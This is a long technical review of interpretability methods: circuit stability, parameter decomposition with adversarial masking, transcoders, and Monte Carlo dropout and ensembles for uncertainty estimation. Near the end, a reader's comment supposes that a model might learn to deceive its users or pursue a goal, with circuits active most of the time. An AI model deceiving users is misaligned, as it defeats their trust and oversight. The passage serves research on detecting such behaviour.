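These experiments cast doubt on the claim that a circuit isolates one task's mechanism. But they removed circuits from the model and did not run them on their own, so they do not test whether a circuit could replace the model on its task.

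### Rerunning the search on new prompts

A circuit search relies on a sample of prompts, so its result has sampling error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this error for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: IOI, matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, and completing a range of years. They randomly resampled the original prompts with replacement 100 times and ran the EAP-IG search on each new set.

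Méloux and colleagues compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 14 have an index of 14/26 = 0.54. The average in these experiments was 0.56. They tentatively suggest requiring at least 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of 20 edges would have to share about 18 to reach that threshold.

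Much of the instability probably arises at the cut-off between kept and removed edges. In exact activation patching on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, and in EAP it was often larger than the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean. That is accurate enough to identify the most important edges, but not to rank edges whose effects differ by a few per cent.

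The circuits were also poor substitutes for the models. On average, their predictions differed from the full model's on 44 per cent of inputs. Larger circuits might have done better, because these were very small. The ones listed for one Llama model have only 3 to 33 edges.

Rewording the prompts had less effect than resampling them, with an average overlap of 0.80 and disagreement on 15 per cent of inputs. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the rewording test left out the verb task, on which the circuits for at least one model gave wrong answers about three quarters of the time.

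Low overlap between circuits shows that the prompts and the method don't single out one set of edges, but different sets may work equally well. A circuit can be unfaithful despite high overlap, because a biased scoring method can select the same wrong edges every time.

Better scoring can reduce the instability. Wu and colleagues modified EAP-IG to weight each gradient by how much the activation changes at that point on the path. Circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

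They also found variation that better scoring cannot remove. When GPT-2 small matched verbs to subjects, its circuits for individual prompts formed two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Rewording had a weaker effect in the study by Méloux and colleagues, possibly because each of their circuits came from a whole set of prompts, which averaged out the differences. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the same task in unlimited ways.

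### Several circuits for one behaviour

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found many circuits that performed this task perfectly on their own. For any one of these circuits, several logical procedures fitted the activations equally well.

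Larger models also have alternative circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for circuits that copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They used prompts made of either common or rare tokens. The 75 circuits they found differed in their edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found only with one kind of token also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules.

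Makou and colleagues point out that many evaluations hide such differences because they keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, even if the search chose only one. Keeping the extra edges raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

Yavuz found that separate subsets of a single group of neurons can sometimes have the same effect. He asked three small models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its hero, Simba, to the villain, Scar. For each question he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba. He ran all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that in 17 of these 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each cause the change. This was more common when the model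 had been less confident of its original answer.

Alternative circuits matter less for prediction than for explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard that requires only accurate prediction or control, and two different circuits can meet it. But circuits that perform equally well on the tested prompts may give different outputs on others.

### Messy circuits and narrow tasks

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the circuits found so far as "quite messy" and often not very faithful to the model. It suggests that a few components may explain part of a behaviour, while many others each contribute slightly.

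An invented example shows why such a tail would be a problem. Suppose that 1,000 components produce a logit difference of 4. Twenty of them contribute 0.15 each, 3 in total, and the other 980 share the remaining 1 equally. A circuit of the top 20 recovers 75 per cent of the difference. Adding the next 20 raises this to only about 75.5 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 800 components, so no small circuit would be accurate. A random sample of the tail, scaled up to the tail's full size, would estimate its total contribution well, but circuit searches discard the tail.

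*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also defends studying narrow tasks. Most components have several uses across all of a model's data, but a component may have only one use on a particular type of sentence. If a researcher cares only about that type, ignoring the component's other uses is an advantage. On this view, a circuit is meant to explain the model's behaviour on one task, so its failure on a different task is no evidence against it.

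This is a fair reply to the complaint that circuits do not reproduce the model everywhere, but it is weaker against failures within the task. According to Makou and colleagues, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that the IOI circuit can fail systematically even on harmless inputs. The dependence on templates is a similar problem, because people would regard the differently worded prompts as the same task.

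The defence therefore works only if the researcher specifies in advance which prompts the claim covers. Anyone using the circuit for prediction must also recognise when a new prompt falls outside that range. The circuit may not help much with this, because the search removed the components not needed for the original prompts.

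## Can a network be split into parts that can be removed in any combination?

A faithfulness test compares the full model with a single sub-network, the circuit alone. If the components outside the circuit are irrelevant to a prompt, the circuit combined with any subset of them should also give the full model's output, but the usual tests do not check this. Parameter decomposition, which learns how to divide a network's weights into removable parts, makes this agreement a training objective.

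### Why heads and neurons may be the wrong parts

One head or neuron often has several unrelated functions. A single function can also extend over several heads, according to *Paper Summary* (2026) by Goodfire, a company that employs several of the researchers behind the latest version of the method. No mask on whole heads can isolate a function spread in this way.

An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can attend to, and it attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. In one layer of Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model, one head attends mostly to the previous token, and researchers would usually attribute this behaviour to that head. The decomposition instead attributes it to one part of the layer's query matrix and one part of its key matrix, both of which have substantial weights in several heads. Removing the interaction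 between these two parts eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them.

### Many ways to divide a matrix

Each part, or subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and multiplies a fixed list of output values by the result. With V for the input weights and U for the output values, the weight matrix W is

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

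There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of parts. For example, a layer that copies two numbers (a, b) unchanged is the sum of a part P that copies the first number and a part Q that copies the second. It is also the sum of a part S that turns (a, b) into ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) and a part T that turns (a, b) into ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

The weights give no reason to prefer one division over the other, but the data can. If every input has only one non-zero number, such as (1, 0) or (0, 3), then P or Q is enough by itself, while the other division always needs both S and T. If the two numbers are always equal or opposite, such as (2, 2) or (2, −2), S and T are the better choice. Decomposition methods search for the division that needs the fewest parts per input, so the result depends on the inputs used.

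A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. Researchers allow this because networks appear to use superposition, meaning that they fit more functions into a layer than it has dimensions.

An earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used parts that each covered all the network's weights, rather than rank-one parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* explains that each part therefore took up as much memory as the network itself. Researchers also had to decide in advance how many parts each input should use, and the method chose those parts using gradients, which can give inaccurate estimates of a part's effect.

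*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes another alternative, local loss landscape decomposition. The method starts from the gradients for individual examples, which show how small changes to the weights would affect the output. It then looks for a set of directions of change that can reconstruct each gradient using only a few of them. Because gradients describe small changes, these directions may not predict what happens when a part is removed completely.

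### Training with random masks

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* assigns each subcomponent a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, on each input. g is lower when more of the subcomponent can be removed without changing the model's output. Measuring g directly would be intractable, so a second network learns to predict it while the subcomponents are being learned.

At each training step, the method draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent and calculates its mask value:

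m = g + (1 − g)r

For example, g = 0.2 and r = 0.5 give a mask value of 0.6. The method then replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + m₃U₃V₃ᵀ + …

and runs the masked model on the same input x. Training reduces two quantities, the difference between the two models' outputs and the total importance:

D(f(x | W), f(x | W′)) and Σ gᵖ

Here f is the model's output, D measures how far apart two outputs are, and p is a positive constant. For language models, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

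With the first term alone, the second network could predict g = 1 for everything, and no mask would remove anything. The second term pushes every g towards zero, so a subcomponent keeps a high g only if removing it at random would noticeably change the output. Two other terms keep the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights and repeat the output comparison with only one layer masked at a time. One random mask per step is enough, because training takes many steps.

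*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that the method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including two on which the attribution-based method did poorly. Christensen and Smith then adapted it to transformers, first decomposing a two-layer model trained to find an earlier occurrence of a token and repeat the token that followed it. The decomposition recovered the expected two-step procedure.

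They also decomposed GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods. Of the 96 active subcomponents, three were active only on one of the athletes' names. Suppressing these three in the original model made it much less likely to name that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other sentence.

Christensen and Smith warn that when a decomposition uses so few examples, most of the model's parts are unused, and training can write new computations into them. The decomposition may then reproduce the model's output with very few parts without showing how the original model produces it. To prevent this, they masked only a random selection of layers at a time, so that each masked layer had to work with original ones.

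### Why every combination has to work

In the copying layer, a decomposition can reproduce every output and still be wrong. If the layer only ever receives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then with P and Q, the first two inputs need one part each and the third needs both. We can then add S, which turns (1, 1) into (1, 1) by itself, and −S, so that the four parts still add up to the original weights.

Each input now seems to need only one part: P for (1, 0), Q for (0, 1) and S for (1, 1). This looks simpler than the true division, and it passes a test that removes all the unneeded parts at once, but it fails when some other combinations are removed.

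| Parts kept | Output for the input (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| S | (1, 1) |
| P, Q, S and −S | (1, 1) |
| P and S | (2, 1) |
| P, Q and S | (2, 2) |
| S and −S | (0, 0) |

The example also contains two parts, S and −S, that cancel each other out. On the input (1, 0), S contributes (0.5, 0.5) and −S contributes (−0.5, −0.5). Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. If every combination has to work, both count as important on this input, which then needs three parts instead of one. The false division needs more parts than the correct one on every input, so training would reject it.

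Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem, in which each training input has its own invented part that produces the right output on that input, and a final part makes the sum equal the original weights. This would be a lookup table that ignores the model's internal workings, and it would fail on new inputs. The danger is real, because the team found it trivial to match the model almost perfectly when they trained for the case in which only the important parts remain.

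The stricter requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations. Suppose one set of parts explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second. If the unneeded parts make no difference in any combination, a model with both sets will work on both inputs. Without this property, explanations for single inputs would not together explain the network.

### Searching for the most damaging mask

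Training with random masks cannot fully ensure that parts can be removed in any combination, because it measures the average damage and not the worst. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after such training, a deliberate search could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore includes this search in training.

The search uses gradient ascent. It calculates how a small change in each r would affect the divergence between the masked and original outputs, moves every r in the direction that increases the divergence, and resets any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 has a mask value of 1 whatever r is, so the search can't mask the important ones. To save computation, training takes only three of these steps per batch of text and continues from the same r values on the next batch.

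The method also includes a remainder, Δ, for each matrix W, equal to W minus the sum of its subcomponents. The remainder's importance is always zero, so masks can remove any amount of it. The full training objective has five terms.

| Term | What training reduces | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | the highest D(f(x \| W), f(x \| W′)) that the search finds | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | the same divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
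| Importance minimality | Σ gᵖ, averaged over tokens | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + s), averaged over tokens | 0.0001 |
| Remainder size | the average squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

In the fourth term, s is the sum of a subcomponent's gᵖ over all tokens in the batch, so it measures how often the model needs that subcomponent. This term is necessary because a rank-one matrix can still combine unrelated functions. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents performed one function when the weighted sum of their inputs was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

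Suppose a subcomponent is fully important on 1,000 tokens and could be split into two parts, each needed on 500 tokens. Importance minimality adds up to 1,000 either way, so it doesn't favour splitting. Frequency minimality adds up to 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970, for the single subcomponent, but 2 × 500 × log₂(501), or about 8,970, for the two parts, so it favours the split.

### Results on a small language model

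Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were in use at the end of training. On average, 205 of these, or about 2 per cent, had an importance above zero at each token position.

The table below shows how well the model predicts text under different masks, none of which include the remainder. The last column gives the share of pretraining compute at which the original model reached the same loss.

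| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Perplexity | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 15.0 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 15.2 | 82% |
| Random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 17.1 | 27% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 18.9 | 12% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 20.5 | 8% |

The seemingly small differences in loss correspond to a lot of training, because a language model's loss falls more and more slowly as training continues. Still, keeping 2 per cent of the parts raised the perplexity only from 15.0 to 18.9, a much better result than any of the layer removals described earlier, although those involved larger models. The comparison is also biased towards the decomposition, which uses a new set of parts for every token, whereas removing a layer affects all tokens.

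The masked model has a lower loss with random masks than with only the important subcomponents. A random mask keeps, on average, half of each subcomponent with an importance of zero, so these subcomponents must still contribute something useful.

Choosing the parts also requires running the full model first. The network that predicts causal importance takes the original model's internal activations from every layer as input, including those for later tokens. It shows which parts the model needed for an output but does not predict that output in advance.

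### What random masks miss

The results were much worse when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging masks. They used a batch of 128 text sequences and measured the divergence from the original model's output after different numbers of search steps.

| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Random masks gave an average divergence of only 0.24 in a slightly easier test that masked a random selection of the weight matrices. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 possible tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 320 steps of the search, the masked model is far worse than this uniform model, even though the search could change only subcomponents that the method rated as less than fully important.

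An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 10,000 unimportant subcomponents each change one token's logit, half by 0.01 and half by −0.01. With all of them present, the contributions cancel. Under random masks, their total has a standard deviation of only about 0.29, because most of the changes still cancel. But a search can keep every positive contribution and remove every negative one, which raises the logit by 50.

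More random samples would hardly help find this combination, because a random mask would almost never separate thousands of positive contributions from thousands of negative ones. The same limit applies to the random ablations used to compute component scores and to circuit tests that use randomly chosen replacement values.

Bushnaq and colleagues studied a model that, given the text "< u , v", predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 55 per cent. The smallest set they found that could make this prediction with everything else removed had 14 subcomponents. That set failed completely when a search could choose masks for the other subcomponents to disrupt the prediction. For a similar prediction, after "< u", the set that had to withstand such a search contained 162 subcomponents. In their announcement on the forum LessWrong, they argue that this casts doubt on most other methods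 of finding sub-networks, which do not search for damaging combinations.

### Is full robustness too strict?

Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should have to withstand every possible mask. Theoretical models of superposition contain many inactive circuits that each add a little noise to the output. This noise is normally harmless because it mostly cancels out, as in the example with 10,000 subcomponents. An unrestricted search could find masks that make the noise add up, so that every circuit appears important. This would rule out descriptions that most people would accept as correct.

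They therefore evaluate the decomposition with the same mask for a whole batch, so that the search has to find combinations that do damage on many texts. As a practical standard, they suggest using the ablations that researchers are likely to perform. Someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology, for example, would remove the subcomponents that matter for biology, and that choice is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text.

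This is a good argument against requiring perfect robustness, but it does not fully excuse the results. The mask that produced a divergence of 40.2 was shared by 128 sequences, so it was not tuned to the noise on any one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect a much more robust decomposition is possible, and they are unsure whether the present one is robust enough for explanations of single inputs to be combined into explanations of the whole model.

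The practical standard also suits editing better than prediction. A damaging mask is no danger to people who use the full model, since they don't apply masks, but it shows that parts judged unimportant can have large effects that normally cancel out. An explanation that omits these parts relies on their effects also cancelling on other inputs, and testing random masks on familiar text cannot establish that they will.

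The problem may come partly from using rank-one subcomponents. If two subcomponents belong to one mechanism, a search can remove one and keep the other, which is a stricter test than removing the whole mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents only after training, and they do not know how much this matters.

### Comparison with transcoders

A common alternative to parameter decomposition is to replace parts of the model with something easier to interpret. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a wider layer that gives similar outputs but has only a few active units at a time. Cross-layer transcoders also let each unit contribute to later layers. Both learn new weights, whereas parameter decomposition divides up the original ones.

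Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their model at once and measured the rise in loss. For a given number of active parts, their decomposition raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder did, under three ways of counting parts. However, researchers usually train transcoders to match each layer's output, while the decomposition was trained to match the model's final output, which is much closer to what this test measures.

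The decomposition lost its advantage over the transcoders when the transcoders were also trained on the model's final output. The best of these transcoders raised the loss by about 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the decomposition. However, the transcoders kept this lead only under the conditions they were trained for. Those trained with each layer receiving the original model's activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each layer instead received the slightly inaccurate output of earlier transcoders. Those trained with inaccurate inputs did badly on the original ones. The decomposition gave similar results with both kinds of input, and also when only one layer was replaced.

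The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of reproducing what each layer does. The decomposition had been trained on many different combinations of masked and original layers. Its stability is probably more valuable for predicting the effects of new ablations than a slightly lower loss in one setting.

When Bushnaq and colleagues made more units available to a transcoder, the number in use grew almost in proportion, and in many cases several narrow units replaced one general unit. The decomposition, by contrast, used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether they made half as many available as in the main experiment or four times as many. This suggests that the number of parts reflects something about the model and not just the investigator's settings.

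The parts themselves varied more from run to run. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run. The average similarity was 0.28, where 1 means that two subcomponents point in the same direction. This is well above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents, but low for parts that are supposed to be natural divisions of the network. Ordinary transcoders reached 0.81 and cross-layer ones 0.61. When inputs and outputs were compared separately, the decomposition did about as well as transcoders trained on the model's final output. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition and consider robustness to ablation a more important goal than consistency.

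### Predicting an edit from a label

If the parts have distinct functions, it should be possible to predict the effect of changing one. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a later case study from Goodfire, tested this on the same model and decomposition. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German text without affecting its English, by changing only the strength of existing subcomponents.

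The first attempt adjusted 16 subcomponents that seemed related to German. This often damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian too, because most of the 16 had labels about foreign languages in general. A language model had written the labels from examples of text on which each subcomponent mattered. Only one label mentioned German and no other language. Adjusting that subcomponent alone raised the loss on German to the level of random guessing and left French and Spanish almost unaffected. Four German tokens were enough to find the right adjustment, while a standard fine-tuning method needed 32 to do as well.

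The edit also damaged Italian, which the label gave no reason to expect. A closer look at the examples showed that the subcomponent was not purely German, so the label was a useful but incomplete guide to the edit's effects. The successful edit also reversed the subcomponent's sign, a larger change than any mask between 0 and 1 can make, so training the decomposition did not guarantee that other text would be unaffected. An earlier edit by Bushnaq and colleagues, which made the model complete every emoticon with a surprised face, was less impressive because fine-tuning on 947 examples was more effective and had fewer side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a task that suited their method.

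### Larger models and frequently used parts

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, but have published results only for very small ones. Their main experiment decomposed 28 million of a model's 67 million parameters and left out the weights that convert tokens into numbers and back.

The computation required could be a serious obstacle. The network that predicts causal importance has roughly 540 million parameters, judging by its listed dimensions, or about eight times as many as the model it analyses. It processed about 13 billion tokens during the decomposition, while the original model was trained on about 52 billion. By this rough count, training the importance network took about twice as much computation as training the original model, not including the search for damaging masks. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models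 to need a better search and a better way to predict importance. They also suggest saving computation by decomposing a model on a narrow set of texts, though this would find only the parts relevant to those texts.

A reader who commented on the announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues raised the more fundamental objection that the method favours parts that matter on few tokens, while the most important mechanisms may be active on many. For example, if a model had learned to deceive its users or plan towards a goal, the circuits responsible might be in use much of the time after its final training.

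One of the researchers replied that the method can find parts in constant use. For example, the two subcomponents responsible for attention to the previous token are important on 97 and nearly 100 per cent of tokens. The researcher also conceded that circuits that are always active together would be hard to separate. In principle, training should separate two frequently used circuits unless they are perfectly correlated, but the researcher did not know whether it would in practice. The previous-token example is weak evidence that it would, because it shows that the method can find one such mechanism in a layer, not that it can distinguish between several.

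## Does disagreement among sampled sub-networks reveal unfamiliar inputs?

Dropout training penalises disagreement among thinned networks only on the training data, so they may disagree on kinds of input missing from that data. If they do, running a sample of them on each new input and measuring their disagreement could indicate when the full network's answer is unreliable. This would not require labelled test data or any knowledge of what the components do.

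### Leaving dropout on

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) developed this idea into a method called Monte Carlo dropout. The method applies to networks trained with dropout and has four steps.

1. Draw T random masks with the same keep probability as in training.
2. Run the input through the T thinned networks.
3. Use the average of their outputs as the prediction.
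4. Use the spread of their outputs as the uncertainty. If the output is a number, this is the variance across the T runs plus a constant for noise in the data.

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 masks to draw smooth graphs, but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate of the average.

In one demonstration, a network learned from about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii and then had to predict values far outside the measured period. With weight scaling, it confidently predicted a value that made no sense. With Monte Carlo dropout, the average prediction was no better, but the sampled predictions varied widely.

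Another network, trained on handwritten digits, received 12 images of a 1 at increasing angles of rotation. It classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. Across 100 thinned networks, the scores of the competing digits overlapped for the middle images. This spread revealed uncertainty that a single confident prediction could have hidden.

On ten standard regression datasets, the method also did at least as well as two other approximate Bayesian methods in nearly every case. But the test examples were random samples from the same datasets as the training examples, so this result is little evidence of how the method handles unfamiliar inputs.

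### Doubt and disagreement

When a classifier's average prediction is uncertain, the thinned networks may all be uncertain, or they may contradict one another. Entropy separates these cases. For two classes, with probability q for the first, it is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This is 1 bit when q is 0.5 and falls to 0 as q approaches 0 or 1. The entropy of the average prediction has two parts:

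H(average prediction) = average H of the single predictions + mutual information

Mutual information is zero if every thinned network gives the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. The name refers to the information shared by the answer and the mask. When it is high, knowing which mask was drawn changes the prediction a great deal. Two samples of thinned networks can have the same average prediction but different mutual information.

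| | Every thinned network gives 0.5 | Half give 0.99 and half give 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Average prediction** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Entropy of the average prediction** | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| **Average entropy of single predictions** | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| **Mutual information** | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

In the left-hand column, all the networks predict that the outcome is uncertain, as they should for a fair coin, and more training data would not help. In the right-hand column, almost every network makes a confident prediction, and half of them must be wrong. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but the entropy of the average prediction does not distinguish between the two.

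### The Bayesian argument

Gal and Ghahramani use an argument from Bayesian statistics to justify treating the spread as epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian assigns a probability to every possible set of weights given the data, rather than choosing one set. These probabilities form the posterior distribution. All plausible sets of weights give similar outputs where the data determine the answer, but their outputs can differ elsewhere.

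Calculating the posterior of a large network is infeasible, so researchers approximate it with a simpler distribution. Gal and Ghahramani use a fixed set of weight matrices with randomly chosen columns set to zero, which is the same as a collection of thinned networks. They show that fitting this distribution as closely as possible to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a type of probabilistic model, leads to the same objective as ordinary dropout training with a penalty on large weights. On this view, dropout training gives an approximate posterior, and running thinned networks draws samples from it.

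Even the closest approximation of a given form can be a bad one. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, conclude that MC dropout is essentially non-Bayesian. In one of their examples, a model with ten weights could represent the true function exactly, but none of its 1,024 thinned versions did, so the method assigned the true function zero probability. That test is rather harsh, since any finite ensemble would probably fail it. Their more serious complaint is that the positions of the thinned networks depend on the choice to set weights to zero, not on what the data leave uncertain.

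### How the dropout rate affects the spread

A posterior should narrow as consistent evidence accumulates. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that duplicating the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because training minimises the average loss, which stays the same when every example is copied.

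Suppose that 100 identical units each output 1 and feed a final weighted sum, and that the right answer is 2 for every training example. If dropout keeps each unit with probability p, minimising the squared error gives each unit a weight of 2/(100p + 1 − p). With p = 0.5, the thinned networks' outputs have a mean of 1.98 and a standard deviation of 0.20. With p = 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.07. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so adding more of them does not change the spread.

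Osband and colleagues admit that their theorem is "somewhat contrived", and there are two replies to it. One is that training can adjust the weights to compensate for the dropout rate. Gal and Ghahramani compared rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in one type of network and found almost the same spread once training had converged. This does not always hold. In the example with 100 units, the same two rates give standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.10.

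The other reply is to let the data determine the rate. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) had already accepted that the dropout rate has to fall as the data grow. They replaced the zeros and ones in the masks with values between 0 and 1, mostly close to either end, so that training could adjust the rate by gradients, as it does the weights. Their objective includes a term that pushes the rate towards 0.5, but this term is divided by the number of examples, so its influence shrinks as the data grow. On points scattered around a straight line, the rates fell from about 0.5 with ten examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the spread fell too. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that this is an improvement, but point out that nothing guarantees how fast the spread shrinks or how close it comes to the exact answer.

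Some recent work on language models still sets the rate by hand. *UAT-LITE* (2026) uses rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for different parts of a transformer. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) turns on dropout at a rate of 0.1 in the attention layers so that even models released with dropout disabled produce some variation. If a model was also trained without dropout, Gal and Ghahramani's derivation does not apply, because it concerns weights learned with dropout. The spread then measures how sensitive the output is to random ablation. A high enough rate will make the thinned networks disagree even about familiar text.

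### Gaps in the training data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested the method on problems with known answers. They trained small networks on points from a curve, with none in the middle of the range, and compared them with a Gaussian process and a network with weights sampled from a Bayesian posterior. Both of the comparison models gave less certain predictions in the gap and outside the training range, while the spread of the thinned networks' predictions stayed about the same everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, the thinned networks made large errors in a region with no training data but disagreed no more there than elsewhere.

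This seems to contradict the carbon dioxide example, but the size of the units' outputs may explain much of the difference. The variance that dropout gives a unit's input depends on the weights and outputs of the units that feed it, and not directly on whether similar inputs occurred in training. Far outside the training range, the outputs of ReLUs keep growing, and the spread grows with them. In a gap within that range, the outputs are probably about as large as on either side. This explanation fits Gal and Ghahramani's own results, in which the spread far from the data kept increasing in networks with ReLUs but levelled off in networks whose units have bounded outputs.

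If this is right, Monte Carlo dropout detects unusually strong activations better than it detects unfamiliar inputs. The evidence comes from toy problems and only one dropout rate, and Djupskås and colleagues want more experiments before anyone rejects the method. Combining networks trained from different random starting weights was a partial remedy. It increased the spread in the gap, and the shape of the spread was closer to the Bayesian one when they omitted dropout.

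### Networks trained separately

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting weights, usually on the same data. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed using deep ensembles to estimate uncertainty. One averages the members' predictions and measures their disagreement as before.

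In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods on data increasingly different from the training data. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) reports that they found no single approach dominates, although deep ensembles did best on most of their measures.

Fort and colleagues offered an explanation in the same year. They measured how often two networks give different answers to the same test inputs, as well as how much their weights differ. Networks trained from different starting points often disagreed. Networks sampled from the neighbourhood of one trained network, for example by dropout, mostly gave the same answers even when their weights differed considerably. A random mask mostly produces a variation on the solution the network has already learned, whereas a new training run can find a different one.

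Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network can match an ensemble's accuracy on out-of-distribution data and its ability to detect such data. On their account, ensembles do better on unfamiliar inputs because they do better on familiar ones, and disagreement among their members adds little.

### Errors that every member shares

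Any method based on disagreement fails when all the members make the same mistake. The 16 sub-networks of the four-component cat classifier split 10 to 6 on the lawn photograph, compared with 12 to 4 on the sofa photograph. The closer split gives some warning, but only because a single component responds to grass.

Suppose instead that 100 units share this job, each subtracting 0.05, and that another 100 share the detection of ears and whiskers, each adding 0.04. With the bias of −2, the full network still gives the lawn photograph a score of 4 − 5 − 2 = −3, so it classifies the animal as a dog. If we keep each unit with a probability of 0.5 and double the outputs of those that remain, the scores of the thinned networks have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.64. Only about one in a million would classify the animal as a cat. The thinned networks are therefore nearly unanimous on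 both the lawn and sofa photographs, although they are right only about the sofa one.

Sampling more masks would not help, because averaging only removes differences between the thinned networks. Training separate networks might not help either, because they would all learn from the same photographs, in which most dogs are on grass, and could pick up the same false cue. An ensemble reveals the problem only if some of its networks have learned to rely on a different cue.

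A language model's answers to the same question can also all agree and be wrong. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) perturbs a model's internal states to produce several lines of reasoning for one question and compares their answers. Across five models and three benchmarks, the error rate was typically between 40 and 70 per cent when few of the answers agreed, and generally below 15 per cent when all of them did. Agreement was therefore a weaker reason to trust an answer than disagreement was to distrust one. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 questions received unanimous answers, with an error rate of 10 per cent, and that the other 100 had an error rate of 55 per cent. Of the 145 errors, 90 would then be unanimous.

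### How much error is visible as disagreement?

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimate how much of a language model's error an ensemble can reveal. Some loss is irreducible, because even a perfect model could not know how every text continues. The rest is reducible, and they divide it into two parts:

- visible: the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss
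- invisible: the ensemble's loss minus the irreducible loss.

If the members have an average loss of 3.0, the ensemble has a loss of 2.9 and the irreducible loss is 2.5, then the members' average loss is 0.5 above the irreducible loss. Of that 0.5, 0.1, or 20 per cent, is visible as disagreement among the members. The other 0.4 includes the errors that all members share. If the ensemble combines predictions with a normalised geometric mean, the visible part exactly equals the average divergence between the ensemble and its members, so measuring it does not require the right answers.

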